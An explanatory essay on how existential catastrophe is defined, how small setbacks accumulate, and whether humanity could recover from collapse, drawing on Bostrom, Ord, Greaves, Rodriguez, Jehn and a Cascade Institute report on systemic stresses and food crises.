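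A whimper can happen only to a posthuman civilisation. If today's civilisation declined and the survivors never advanced again, Bostrom would call it a crunch, which may be fast or slow. A population that dwindled to nothing over several centuries would fit none of his categories, because bangs must be relatively sudden, human life continues in a crunch, and shrieks and whimpers both require posthumanity. Bostrom left gradual loss of fertility off his list of bangs because he considered it too unlikely, but it would also be too slow to count as one. His general definition of existential risk still covers slow extinction, because it specifies an outcome but not how quickly that outcome must happen.

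### Expected value and the ten losses

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes two imaginary totalitarian regimes. The first rules the Earth for thousands of years with no possibility of escape, until a supervolcano kills everyone. If only extinction counted as an existential catastrophe, the catastrophe would be the eruption, although the regime had already done most of the damage. The second regime leaves a slight chance of escape. It is unclear whether this takeover meets Bostrom's 2013 definition, which requires a permanent loss of potential. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people would have the same reasons to prevent it. But if it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent.

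Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a free future is worth 100 units, a future under a global regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escaping the regime is 5%. The regime's takeover then reduces expected value from 100 to 5, so it is an existential catastrophe. If the regime later eliminates any chance of escape, expected value falls from 5 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe because it destroys all the remaining expected value. A single decline can therefore include several existential catastrophes, which is hard to reconcile with the one decisive moment in Ord's later book.

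Each of those catastrophes still has to be large. Suppose instead that humanity suffers ten setbacks, each of which destroys a fifth of whatever value is left:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If ten setbacks each destroy 20% of the remaining value, the combined loss is 59% after the fourth and 89% after the tenth. Greaves (2023) suggests in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that losing a "large fraction" of value might mean losing 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. Each setback falls well short of both thresholds. The combined loss passes 50% with the fourth setback and is just below 90% after the tenth, and an eleventh would take it to 91%. If an existential catastrophe must be a single event, then by the 50% standard, losing 89% at once would be an existential catastrophe, but losing it over these ten setbacks would not.

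Measuring each loss against what is left also has the odd result that the first setback, which destroys 20 units, does not count as an existential catastrophe, while closing the last escape from the regime, which destroys 5, does. Measuring every loss against the original 100 would remove this oddity but not the gap, since the ten losses would then be 20, 16, 12.8 and so on, each smaller than the last.

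These figures are invented, and nobody can measure the value of humanity's future to within a fifth. But whatever the figures, any definition that sets a minimum size for a single event will exclude a large loss made up of small enough events.

### Greaves's four families of definition

Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, sorts the possible definitions into four families. They differ in how well they can accommodate a slow process.

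| Family | What counts as an existential catastrophe | Can a slow process count? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Yes, once the last survivors die |
| Actual value | An event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future | Yes, but each small cause may count as well |
| Expected value | An event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of that future | Only as a single event, or as a change between two chosen dates |
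| Potential | The destruction of humanity's long-term potential | It depends on the meaning of "potential" |

A definition that equates existential catastrophe with extinction covers a population that dies out over centuries, because extinction can take any length of time. Greaves considers this definition too narrow because it leaves out permanent tyranny and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

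Definitions in terms of actual value have the opposite fault of including too many events. In one of Greaves's examples, somebody helps a stranger across the road, which changes who is born later and leads a century afterwards to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Under these definitions, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe because it brought about the loss. Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps acceptable, since nobody could have predicted the takeover and it would have been no reason not to help. Accumulating harms would produce such results routinely. If a collapse required all ten setbacks, each of them brought it about, so there were ten existential catastrophes instead of none.

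Greaves rejects the view that an existential catastrophe must contain its own harm, as the Boxing Day tsunami includes the deaths it caused. Her reason is that nearly all the harm existential catastrophes do is spread over the whole of the future. She considers requiring a reasonably predictable link between the event and the loss, but thinks it may then be more natural to use expected value.

One of her expected-value definitions compares two moments and does not require an event of any particular kind between them. In simplified notation, an existential catastrophe occurs between an earlier time and a later one if

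E₁ − E₂ > α(E₁ − Eₓ)

E₁ and E₂ are the expected value of humanity's future at the two times, using objective chances. Eₓ is what the expected value would be if humanity immediately but painlessly went extinct, and α is the fraction that counts as large. The interval between the two times can be any length. If the first time is before the ten setbacks, the second is after them, Eₓ is zero and α is 50%, then the left side is 89 and the right side is 50. An existential catastrophe has occurred over that interval, even though none occurs over any interval containing only one setback.

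This definition is weak because it relies on objective chances. If physics is deterministic, whatever happens had a chance of 1, so the chances must come from some higher-level theory, and it is unclear whether that should be psychology, political science or something else. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are roughly how likely things are given someone's evidence. Her preferred definition depends on how much expected value a particular event would permanently destroy, so ten setbacks again fall outside it unless together they can count as one event.

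Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, so the fourth family has the same problems as the third. She rejects two other readings. The first is the value of the best future that is still possible, which hardly anything would reduce. In her example of a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing, the best possible future is as good after the takeover as before. A slow decline would likewise leave potential unchanged as long as there was some remote chance of recovery. The second reading is how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible. Potential would then stay high during a slow decline until even the best efforts could not reverse it. Greaves rejects this reading because, in many of the scenarios people worry about, the problem is that humanity will not act wisely.

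### Ways of closing the gap

The simplest repair is to count the whole process as one event, just as the First World War counts as one event although it lasted four years and included thousands of battles. Greaves prefers not to call just any fact an event, and would not use the word for the fact that humanity never settles space, but ten setbacks are things that happen. It is harder to say what unites them. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, describe processes in which a threat weakens a system's ability to respond, making it more vulnerable still. When criminals take over a city by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police, each step makes the next one easier, so it is natural to speak of a single takeover.

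Ten unrelated setbacks in different centuries have no such connection. Someone could group any number of them, or everything bad that has ever happened. If every grouping counts as a single event, every ruined future involves an existential catastrophe and Ord's requirement excludes nothing. The catastrophe's date also becomes vague. People living in the middle of a two-hundred-year event could not say whether the catastrophe had happened, and historians might never agree on when it began.

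Another option is to date the catastrophe to the point of no return, after which humanity has at most a negligible chance of avoiding or reversing the outcome. Ord does this in passages Aird quotes, where he explains that when he estimates the risk from something with delayed effects, such as climate change, he means the chance that the point of no return comes within a hundred years. This keeps Ord's idea of a decisive moment even when no single event is decisive. If humanity could have recovered after the sixth setback but not after the seventh, the catastrophe dates to the seventh, even though that setback was no worse than the others and would have been survivable on its own.

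The point of no return may be impossible to detect. Greaves describes a dictatorship that has used advanced AI to make its rule permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and a resistance movement goes on hoping for generations. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and discovering the truth would only be evidence of it. But this result depends on how the probabilities are calculated. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, and that the future has a value of 0 if it is and 100 if it is not. Expected value is 90, but it drops to 0 when they learn the truth, which makes the discovery look like a catastrophe. Greaves therefore prefers a calculation called counterfactual imaging, which is based on what the discovery would cause. It would not cause the regime to become permanent, so expected value stays at 90. For the same reason, a scientific report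 that revealed an advanced decline would not be part of that decline.

There may also be no exact point of no return. If the chance of recovery falls from 60% to 40%, then to 20%, 5% and 1%, where to draw the line is a matter of choice. Ord deliberately leaves his thresholds vague and allows that some remote chance of recovery may remain. If each of the ten losses is permanent as soon as it happens, there are ten points of no return, each for a fifth of what was left. Dating the catastrophe by its point of no return works well for a decline that people could reverse until it gathered too much momentum, but poorly for one that proceeds by small permanent steps.

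The most thorough fix is to define existential catastrophe by the end state, regardless of how it came about. Ten small losses then matter as much as one large loss with the same result. One drawback is that nobody living through a collapse could be sure that an existential catastrophe had happened, because whether the damage is permanent depends on the whole of the future. The definition may also be too broad. It would imply a catastrophe lasting billions of years on a planet where life could have arisen but never did. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it is clearer to call this a failure to achieve something good.

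Defining an existential catastrophe by its end state also requires a standard for how bad that state must be. Cremer and Kemp (2024) object in *Democratising Risk* that definitions based on lost value rest on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that most people do not share. Counting only extinction would avoid much of this dispute, but it would leave out a permanent collapse that nearly everyone would want to prevent. The objection applies equally to definitions based on expected value, so it is no reason to go back to defining a catastrophe as a single event. The end state is still the better guide to what people should avoid, while the point of no return is more useful for working out how long they have to avoid it.

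### Greater danger and actual loss

The ten setbacks could be interpreted in two ways. Each might reduce the value of humanity's future by a fifth, for instance by permanently destroying resources. After ten setbacks, the future is then certain to be worth only 11 units. Alternatively, each might reduce the chance of a fully good future by a fifth, as the loss of a safeguard could. There is then an 11% chance of a future worth 100 units and an 89% chance of one worth nothing. The expected value is the same in both cases, but in the first humanity has already lost most of what it could have had, while in the second it is in terrible danger but may still lose nothing.

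A definition based on expected value can count a period of great danger as a catastrophe, even if the danger passes. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between a third and a half. If we assume for the sake of argument that such a war would have destroyed everything of value, expected value fell by the same proportion during the crisis. Slightly worse odds would have taken the fall past the 50% threshold. October 1962 would then have counted as an existential catastrophe, followed within days by an equally large gain. It seems more accurate to say that humanity ran a huge risk and avoided catastrophe.

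The opposite mistake is possible when people see a decline coming, because humanity could then go from a flourishing civilisation to a ruined one without any fall in expected value. If everyone knows from the start that all ten setbacks will happen, expected value is already 11 before the first, and none of them reduces it further. Greaves accepts a version of this result. On this kind of definition, a bad outcome that was already almost certain is not an existential catastrophe when it arrives, because it was close to being the status quo.

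We can tell a dangerous condition from a ruinous one by asking what would happen if nothing else went wrong. A world with empty grain stores and governments that no longer trust each other is more likely to suffer an existential catastrophe, and Ord calls such conditions risk factors. But people could refill the stores and repair the alliances within a few decades if no further disaster struck. By contrast, a group of survivors too small to sustain itself would die out even if every later harvest was good. Ord would treat the disaster that left so few survivors as an extinction event, although the last of them might die generations later.

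## When a loss can no longer be recovered from

A disaster that killed half of humanity would be by far the deadliest in history, yet it would leave about four billion people, as many as were alive in 1974. If the survivors' descendants eventually rebuilt what was lost, the disaster would not have been existential. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* cites the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that extinction would be a much greater tragedy than the deaths of even 99% of people, because most of its harm would come from preventing all future generations.

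Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, split the danger from a catastrophe into two parts. They write about artificial intelligence, but the formula holds for any catastrophe:

P(catastrophe and existential outcome) = p × (1 − Q)

Here p is the probability of the catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity then avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of control over its future. Suppose two catastrophes would each kill a billion people, and each has a 5% chance of happening. If Q is 99% for the first and 60% for the second, the first adds 0.05 percentage points to existential risk and the second adds 2, which is forty times as much.

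### Delayed, unlikely or impossible

An existentially adverse outcome has occurred only if recovery is impossible, or so nearly impossible that the difference hardly matters. People who predict that humanity would never recover from a disaster may only have grounds for thinking that recovery would be slow or improbable. A slow recovery is not an existential loss if humanity has time to complete it. If recovery is merely improbable, existential risk is high but the outcome has not yet occurred.

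Unlike an impossible recovery, an improbable one could become likely over a long period, because survivors could try more than once. If each attempt to rebuild had a 20% chance of success, ten attempts would give humanity an 89% chance of recovering. But if each failed attempt used up fuel or soil and so halved the next attempt's chance, to 10%, then 5% and so on, the total chance of recovery would level off at about 35%, however long people kept trying. A series of failed attempts could therefore make a loss permanent even if no single failure was decisive.

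Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent, because permanence depends on the whole of the future, and even a very long wait proves little. In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Florian Jehn (2024) estimated that going from hunting and gathering to a modern industrial society would take about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He allowed roughly 2,000 years to establish agriculture, 2,500 to develop complex pre-industrial states (based on a study of 23 regional histories) and 500 to industrialise (based on the falling share of workers in farming). Jehn assumed favourable conditions throughout, including a stable, warm climate, and he pieced the sequence together from different societies. If he is roughly right, people living without factories 2,000 years after a collapse could still be recovering at the expected pace.

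Showing that a loss is permanent therefore requires a reason why no later generation could recover from it. Sienicki and Sienicki also require such a reason, and point out that failing to recover by a particular date is not enough. These reasons can be wrong. For example, a chemist who listed the world's fuels in 1700 would have left out uranium, which nobody had discovered yet.

### What has to come back

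Writers on collapse disagree about what recovery would mean, partly because they define collapse differently. Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?* (2020) defines it as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems, such as power, water and industrial farming, for more than six months. Humanity might recover from that within a year. The video channel A Happier World, which summarised a chapter of the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022), defines it as the loss of the ability to make most industrial technology, which could take centuries to reverse.

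Population, industry, knowledge and control over the future need not return together. According to an estimate Rodriguez cites, advanced subsistence farming could feed as many as three billion people on mostly vegetarian diets, so the population could return to its 1960 level without any industry. Life in such a world might be good, but nobody could deflect an asteroid. Industry could also return without control over the future, for example under a government that nobody could remove.

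Haydn Belfield wrote a chapter on recovery for *How Worlds Collapse* (2023). In a comment on A Happier World's script, he said its main conclusion was that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but neither can be ruled out. He thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they might be much worse for progress than today's.

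For Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery requires only that people keep or regain enough capacity for a viable future and real influence over it, not that they recreate present institutions. They also note that research on civilisation's long-term trajectories by Seth Baum and colleagues (2019) includes futures in which human descendants or other successors carry on. If those successors count, even the end of *Homo sapiens* might not be an existential loss. Whether they count is a question of values that evidence about food or fuel could not settle.

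### Enough survivors and enough food

Rodriguez judged how likely each of three catastrophes would be to cause extinction within about a generation. She started from a population of eight billion and assumed that no second catastrophe followed.

| Deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction, in Rodriguez's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
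| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure; severe cooling | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure; temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

These judgements are tentative. Rodriguez spent at most ten hours on any one question and about an hour on several, and she describes the work as a first step. She also left out the possibility that humanity survives but stagnates.

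Her best argument is that very few people would have to survive. She puts the minimum viable population, the number needed for enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth, at 100 to 1,000. For comparison, the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Survivors would probably also be scattered, so a drought or an epidemic in one place would spare people elsewhere. If there are n groups, each with a probability p of dying out, and their fates are independent, then

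P(extinction) = pⁿ

If 800,000 survivors are split into 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of human extinction is about 1 in 3,000. If they are split into 80 groups of 10,000 with the same failure rate, it is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too high for groups of 10,000. At 90%, the highest rate she considers plausible, the chance of extinction falls to about 1 in 5,000.

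This calculation assumes that the groups are independent, and Rodriguez admits that they might not be. A darkened sky would affect them all, and survivors everywhere might be too traumatised or suspicious to cooperate. If there is a 2% chance of something that kills every group, the total chance of extinction is at least 2%, however many groups there are. In the example with 800 groups, that is about 60 times the original figure. The formula is therefore good evidence that local misfortunes would not wipe out a scattered population, but it does not estimate the chance of a disaster that strikes every group.

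Small groups would also have to find each other. If the 800,000 lived in bands of ten, Rodriguez calculates that a band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. She assumes that the bands are evenly spread, that no seas or mountains separate them and that they want to meet. People who feared infection or robbery might hide instead, though probably not everywhere for a whole generation. Overall, she guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not at between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even without damage to the climate or infrastructure.

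Food would at first come from shops and warehouses. Rodriguez roughly estimates that existing stocks would feed billions of people for several months to a year, or a much smaller population for up to a decade or more, if people ate the food before it spoiled. City-dwellers could use that time to learn to farm and fish, and one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Billions might starve or die fighting over supplies, but she expects the violence to subside once there was enough food for the survivors.

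Humanity's survival seems least likely if soot darkens the sky. In the models Rodriguez cites, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern by 5 to 10°C. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, reports an estimate that more than five billion people could die in such a war, but also a competing study that predicts less soot and milder effects. Rodriguez expects some farming to remain possible in places such as New Zealand and Australia, and the cooling to end within about ten years. David Denkenberger, whose organisation ALLFED studies how to feed people after such disasters, told her he did not expect the population to fall below its minimum viable size.

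*Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* (2020) quotes Ord's view that nuclear winter is unlikely to cause an unrecoverable collapse, especially because New Zealand and south-east Australia are coastal and New Zealand is an unlikely target. The post is less optimistic. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so it can no longer refine its own crude oil into diesel. New Zealanders could probably feed themselves without much diesel, but keeping an industrial society going would be much harder.

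### Knowledge, energy and materials

Survivors would inherit libraries and millions of machines to take apart, which the people who first industrialised did not have. But much practical knowledge is local or unwritten. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition died because they did not know how to hunt in the Arctic, where Inuit lived well. Rodriguez looked in a popular survival manual for the techniques that would have saved several such expeditions and found nearly all of them, or close substitutes. That is encouraging, although techniques such as finding a seal's breathing hole are harder to carry out than to read about.

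Advanced skills are easier to lose. Islanders in the Torres group in Vanuatu once lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes, and Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete for over a thousand years, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Skills may also decay faster in small populations, where fewer pupils surpass their teachers. Modern industry is also vulnerable because a manufacturer may make each part of a microchip in a different factory. Survivors with only one of those factories could not make a chip, even if they had all its manuals. Humanity would very probably keep enough knowledge to farm, but relearning how to run an industrial economy could take many generations.

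The most serious doubt about recovery concerns energy, especially coal. Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022) reports MacAskill's argument that people should leave fossil fuels in the ground partly so that a later civilisation could use them to restart. A Happier World calculates that if 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would equal the population of 2500 BC, but would have tools and machines to copy. It expects them to industrialise again, but warns that this would be extremely hard without easily accessible coal. In an essay that MacAskill (2022) recommended, Lewis Dartnell, the author of a guide to rebuilding civilisation, also concludes that industrialising again without fossil fuels would be difficult.

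Survivors could, however, make charcoal from wood and get power from rivers and wind. Jehn points out that metals might be easier to obtain than before, since people have already refined them and survivors would only have to melt them down. If 1% of people survived, each would also have a hundred times as much of whatever coal remained, but much of it would be in deep seams that they could not reach without pumps and other machinery.

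Expensive energy might prevent recovery, not just slow it. In a farming society, a small rise in output tends to feed a larger population, leaving nobody much richer and little to invest in machines. A society escapes this pattern only if its output grows faster than its population for a long time, and cheap coal may have made that possible in Britain. Without cheap coal, people might improve their tools for millennia and never industrialise. Nobody knows how likely this is, because industrialisation arguably began independently only once, and historians still disagree about why. Depleted coal is therefore only weak evidence that recovery would be impossible, though it is a good reason to expect a slower one.

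### A tolerable climate and time to rebuild

MacAskill doubts that even severe warming would directly cause civilisation to collapse. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that farming would suffer in the tropics, but temperate regions would do better, land at higher latitudes would thaw, and rich countries could adapt. This argument is reasonable if rich countries still exist, but survivors of a collapse would face the same heat without the irrigation systems, plant breeders and trade that make adaptation possible.

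Historical evidence also suggests that rebuilding needs a stable climate. People took up farming independently in several regions, but only after the last ice age ended about 11,700 years ago, when modern humans had already existed for nearly 200,000 years. Jehn therefore thinks that people might not return to agriculture if the climate changes too much. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* cites a recent assessment which found that warming of 1.5 to 2°C would very likely tip six of sixteen major parts of the climate system into self-sustaining change. These changes include the long-term loss of the West Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a more extreme possibility, in which very high carbon dioxide levels break up a type of low cloud and add another 8°C of warming, but the researchers who modelled it stressed how uncertain it was.

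Some land would remain farmable, but an unstable climate could keep ruining harvests for longer than any community could store grain. It therefore threatens the rise of cities and industry more than survival.

Survivors would also need a long enough pause before the next disaster. The best evidence that they would get one is that natural disasters rarely kill a large share of humanity. Even in 1931, the deadliest year of the last century for natural disasters, they killed just under 0.2% of the world's population. Regional shocks would also have difficulty destroying a scattered population, and earlier societies often recovered from them. But 800,000 people could withstand far fewer deaths than eight billion could. Rodriguez thinks natural shocks would probably reduce them to tens of thousands in the following decades, close to the range where she expects extinction to become more likely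 than not. She is unsure whether she has underestimated how often such shocks would occur.

A society that has fallen further also needs a longer pause between shocks to recover. If shocks large enough to undo a recovery came at random, once every 1,000 years on average, a 500-year recovery would have a 61% chance of finishing without one, while a 5,000-year recovery would have less than a 1% chance.

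Natural extinction is a smaller worry over the same period. At Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' strictest bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, the risk over 5,000 years is about 0.6%. Baum objects that this bound ignores the fragility of modern civilisation, but his objection is weaker after a collapse, because scattered farmers do not depend on power grids. The objection still applies to dangers that modern civilisation would leave behind.

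### Dangers that a collapse would release

A latent risk is a danger that becomes active only when the arrangements now keeping it in check fail. Nuclear reactors are an example. Rodriguez counts about 440 civilian reactors, plus tens or hundreds of military ones. They have systems to keep water circulating around the fuel if the staff disappear, but some of these systems depend on backup generators. If a generator broke down and nobody repaired it, the core could overheat and release radioactive material.

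This would kill people and spoil farmland, but it would probably not end humanity. The Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 155,000 square kilometres, about 2% of Australia's area, and only a small part of that was lethal. If all 440 civilian reactors failed as badly and none of the contaminated areas overlapped, they would cover less than half of the world's land. Many reactors are close together, so the areas would overlap, and Australia has only one reactor.

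Leftover weapons could be more dangerous if the survivors were all in one region. Rodriguez imagines a nuclear war that leaves survivors only in part of Australia, where one group uses a nuclear weapon against another without realising that the fallout could make the area uninhabitable for everyone. She thinks this unlikely, partly because people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to launch one. A future technology could also endanger survivors. If governments cooled the planet by continually spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere from planes, a collapse that stopped the flights would bring back the suppressed warming within years, while survivors were trying to grow food.

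The depletion of surface coal is another of these dangers, because a society rebuilding after a collapse might badly need that coal, even though a country with solar panels and nuclear power hardly does. Someone looking only for causes of collapse would overlook all of these dangers, because each matters most after a collapse has happened.

### Permanence without collapse

People could also permanently lose their prospects while remaining numerous and well fed. Sienicki and Sienicki call humanity permanently disempowered only if people have lost meaningful influence over the future and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Many people in history have met the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet because regimes have fallen when neighbours invaded, heirs fought each other, money ran out or officials changed sides.

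A regime with even a small, constant chance of losing power will almost certainly fall eventually. If a world government had a 1% chance of losing power each century, it would have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 100,000. To rule for good, it would have to keep reducing that 1% chance. Conquering the whole world would remove the danger of invasion, but it would not prevent quarrels over the succession or make officials loyal. Advanced AI, however, might reduce a ruler's dependence on heirs and officials.

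Permanent stagnation would need a different explanation, since it doesn't require anyone to be in charge. MacAskill, as Bella Caledonia quotes him, argues that a world without growth would have weaker economic reasons for critical thinking and science, and would instead favour values such as hierarchy and conformity, which would make growth less likely to resume. He mentions a hypothesis that the Islamic Golden Age ended partly because an anti-scientific ideology helped political elites entrench their power. Even if this is true, the decline was regional, and scholars elsewhere continued the work.

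A worldwide stagnation that rested only on attitudes would be unstable for the same reason. Every society would have to keep rejecting new technology, although any one of them could gain wealth and weapons by adopting it. Forcing them all to refuse would probably require surveillance and transport that a poor, stagnant world did not have. If people with little technology never advanced again, the cause would more likely be physical, such as exhausted fuel or a hostile climate. A technologically advanced world would have no such shortage, but its rulers might be able to prevent change everywhere. Belfield's question about who would govern a recovered world matters because rebuilding industry could give a bad government the tools to make itself permanent.

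## How lesser harms combine, and what past societies show

Each of the ten setbacks in the earlier example destroyed a fifth of the remaining value, regardless of the others, but real harms affect one another. A drought does more damage in a country that has just fought a war, while people who have lived through several droughts may have learned to build reservoirs. Whether lesser harms could lead to an existentially adverse outcome depends a great deal on which effect is stronger, and the best evidence comes from societies that went through many shocks.

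### Four kinds of accumulation

Harms can accumulate in at least four ways.

| What happens | Social example | Would a long gap between harms help? |
|---|---|---|
| Damage adds up | A government borrows in every emergency and never repays | Only if people use the gap to repair the damage |
| Resilience wears down | People whom officials misled in one flood ignore the next evacuation order | Yes, if trust returns |
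| Simultaneous harms worsen one another | A hurricane drives families into crowded shelters during an epidemic | Yes, almost completely |
| Options for response disappear | Shops stop taking cash, so a network failure stops all trade | Not much, since options also disappear in quiet times |

In the simplest case, the damage from separate harms adds up. If a government borrows a tenth of a year's national income in each of five emergencies, it ends up owing an extra half of a year's national income, whatever order the emergencies come in.

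A loss of resilience is harder to notice because its effects may not be visible until the next shock. Suppose 1,000 people live on a flood plain and 90% obey an evacuation order, leaving 100 in the path of the water. If officials handle that flood so badly that only 60% obey the next order, 400 people stay behind. A second flood of the same height would then endanger four times as many people.

Harms that strike together can do more damage than they would separately. If a hurricane hits during an epidemic, infection spreads through the shelters, and some of the nurses who would have treated the injured are ill at home.

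Options can disappear without anything that people would call a harm. Shops that refuse cash save time, and banks that close branches save money, so both decisions may be sensible. But when the payment network fails, nobody in the town can buy food, whereas twenty years earlier they would have used banknotes. Options also disappear when farmers abandon older crop varieties or factories scrap the machines they have replaced. Going back is difficult once the equipment has gone and the people who knew how to use it have retired.

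### The ball and the ladders

Liu and colleagues described risk in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. Researchers who apply the theory of complex systems to global catastrophes add *amplification*, the process by which a hazard causes far more damage than its direct impact. Vulnerability is a property that a society has before anything goes wrong, while amplification happens afterwards. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal. The direct impact was one stuck ship, but it cost billions of dollars in lost trade because so much shipping depended on one narrow channel. (These researchers also include latent risk, which stays dormant until conditions change.)

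The state of the world is like a ball in a valley. Small shocks push the ball up the side, and it rolls back. The slopes represent everything that restores normal life, such as insurance, spare parts, and neighbours who help each other. A large enough push sends the ball over the ridge, and it rolls by itself into another valley, which might be a collapsed society. The push is the hazard, and the roll down the far side is amplification. Vulnerability is greater if the first valley is shallow, the far slope is steep, or the second valley represents a worse outcome.

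Accumulated harms can make the valley shallower without moving the ball from the bottom, so everyday life looks normal until a push that would once have been harmless takes the ball over the ridge. This picture is very simplified. A real society can change in many directions at once, and a hazard can be amplified without the society crossing any ridge, for instance when one disaster sets off another.

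Connecting things can reduce the average number of failures while making it more likely that everything fails at once. In one thought experiment, a hundred ladders lean against a wall. Tying them together makes each less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. If each separate ladder has a 1% chance of falling in a year, and tying them together reduces this to 0.1%, the expected number of fallen ladders drops from one a year to one every ten years. But a hundred separate ladders would practically never all fall in the same year, while the tied ladders would do so about once in a thousand years. Someone who mainly wanted to always have a ladder standing would do better to leave them untied.

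The world has become more interconnected, like the tied ladders. The number of air passengers rose from two to four billion a year between 2000 and 2019, and food trade has grown substantially in recent decades. Food production also relies increasingly on a few staple grains and a few exporting countries. Most people now depend for their survival on fertiliser factories, farm machinery and other technology that no single person fully understands. These changes make the world richer and help it absorb small shocks. They probably also make the largest failures more likely and more severe, although nobody has measured by how much.

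These developments result partly from choices by a small number of companies and states, which talk of a "global system" can obscure. Seventy-eight companies and state producers account for more than 70% of all carbon dioxide emissions to date, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But many of the choices that make the world more fragile are small and reasonable. For example, a company may decide not to keep a month's worth of spare parts because it would have to pay for them every year, while its competitors would benefit if the stock prevented a wider shortage.

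### Stresses and triggers

*Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025), a report by Canada's Cascade Institute for financial firms that want to anticipate crises, separates slow causes of crisis from fast ones. A *stress* builds up over years or decades and weakens a system's ability to recover. A *trigger* lasts seconds to weeks and pushes the weakened system into crisis. The report identifies 14 worldwide stresses, including climate heating, economic inequality and distrust of institutions, and lists which of nine vital systems, such as food, health and energy, each one affects. Most stresses affect several systems, so crises in two systems may coincide because they share a cause, even if neither crisis set off the other.

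They divide stresses into three forms. Pressures build up and then suddenly release, like the strain that causes an earthquake. Contradictions are processes that undermine themselves, as when unregulated markets produce pollution that damages the environment those markets need. Vulnerabilities are new ways to fail that a system develops as it grows more complex. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, for example, banks around the world had close ties and held similar assets, so trouble in one part of the American mortgage market nearly brought down global banking.

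Lawrence and colleagues' main example is COVID-19. The trigger was a virus that passed to humans and began to spread. The stresses included growing contact between people and animals, fast global transport, and the poor condition of many hospitals. They say health systems have since returned to their earlier state, except that more health workers have burned out and more people believe false claims about vaccines. If so, the pandemic reduced resilience even though the world recovered from it.

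Because triggers are hard to predict, Lawrence and colleagues want analysts to track stresses instead. As a stress worsens, more events could trigger a crisis. If only a once-in-a-century drought could push a country into crisis, the chance of such a drought in any ten years is about 10%. If the country weakens until a once-in-a-decade drought would be enough, the chance rises to 65%, although the climate has not changed.

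Lawrence and colleagues write that an event becomes a trigger only because stresses have already eroded resilience. This account can become circular, because anyone who looks hard enough after a crisis will find some long-standing problem to call a stress. It also doesn't fit every case, since a 100-kilometre asteroid would cause a crisis without any earlier stress. Their definition guards against circularity by requiring that a stress demonstrably make recovery slower or more expensive. Researchers can measure recovery times before a crisis happens, and archaeologists have tried to do this for past societies.

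### From a failed harvest to the next shock

A food crisis could combine several kinds of accumulation. Suppose exporters normally ship 100 million tonnes of grain a year and a drought removes 10 million. Governments in other exporting countries, worried about prices at home, hold back another 20 million. Importers are then 30 million tonnes short, although the drought accounts for only 10 million. Prices rise, people riot because they cannot afford bread, and a government dealing with riots is less able to cope with the next shock.

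| Link | Has it happened? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A harvest fails and governments ban exports | Yes | Russia banned grain exports in August 2010 after a severe drought |
| Export bans push prices up | Yes, usually | The world price of rice roughly tripled in 2007–2008 as India, Vietnam and others restricted exports |
| High prices contribute to unrest | Yes, along with other causes | Haitians rioted over food prices in April 2008 |
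| Unrest weakens the response to the next shock | Plausible, but difficult to prove | Haiti was still waiting for a new government when storms struck in August 2008 |

The rice crisis is a striking case of amplification because there was no major harvest failure. Governments restricted exports largely because they feared a shortage, and their restrictions made rice scarce on the world market.

The last link is the most important for accumulation, because without it the world would have a bad year and recover. Haiti's senate dismissed the prime minister after the riots in April, and his successor did not take office until September. Four storms hit the country in August and early September and killed about 800 people. A working government might have evacuated more people. But Haiti was poor and its hillsides had lost most of their trees, so many would probably have died in the floods anyway.

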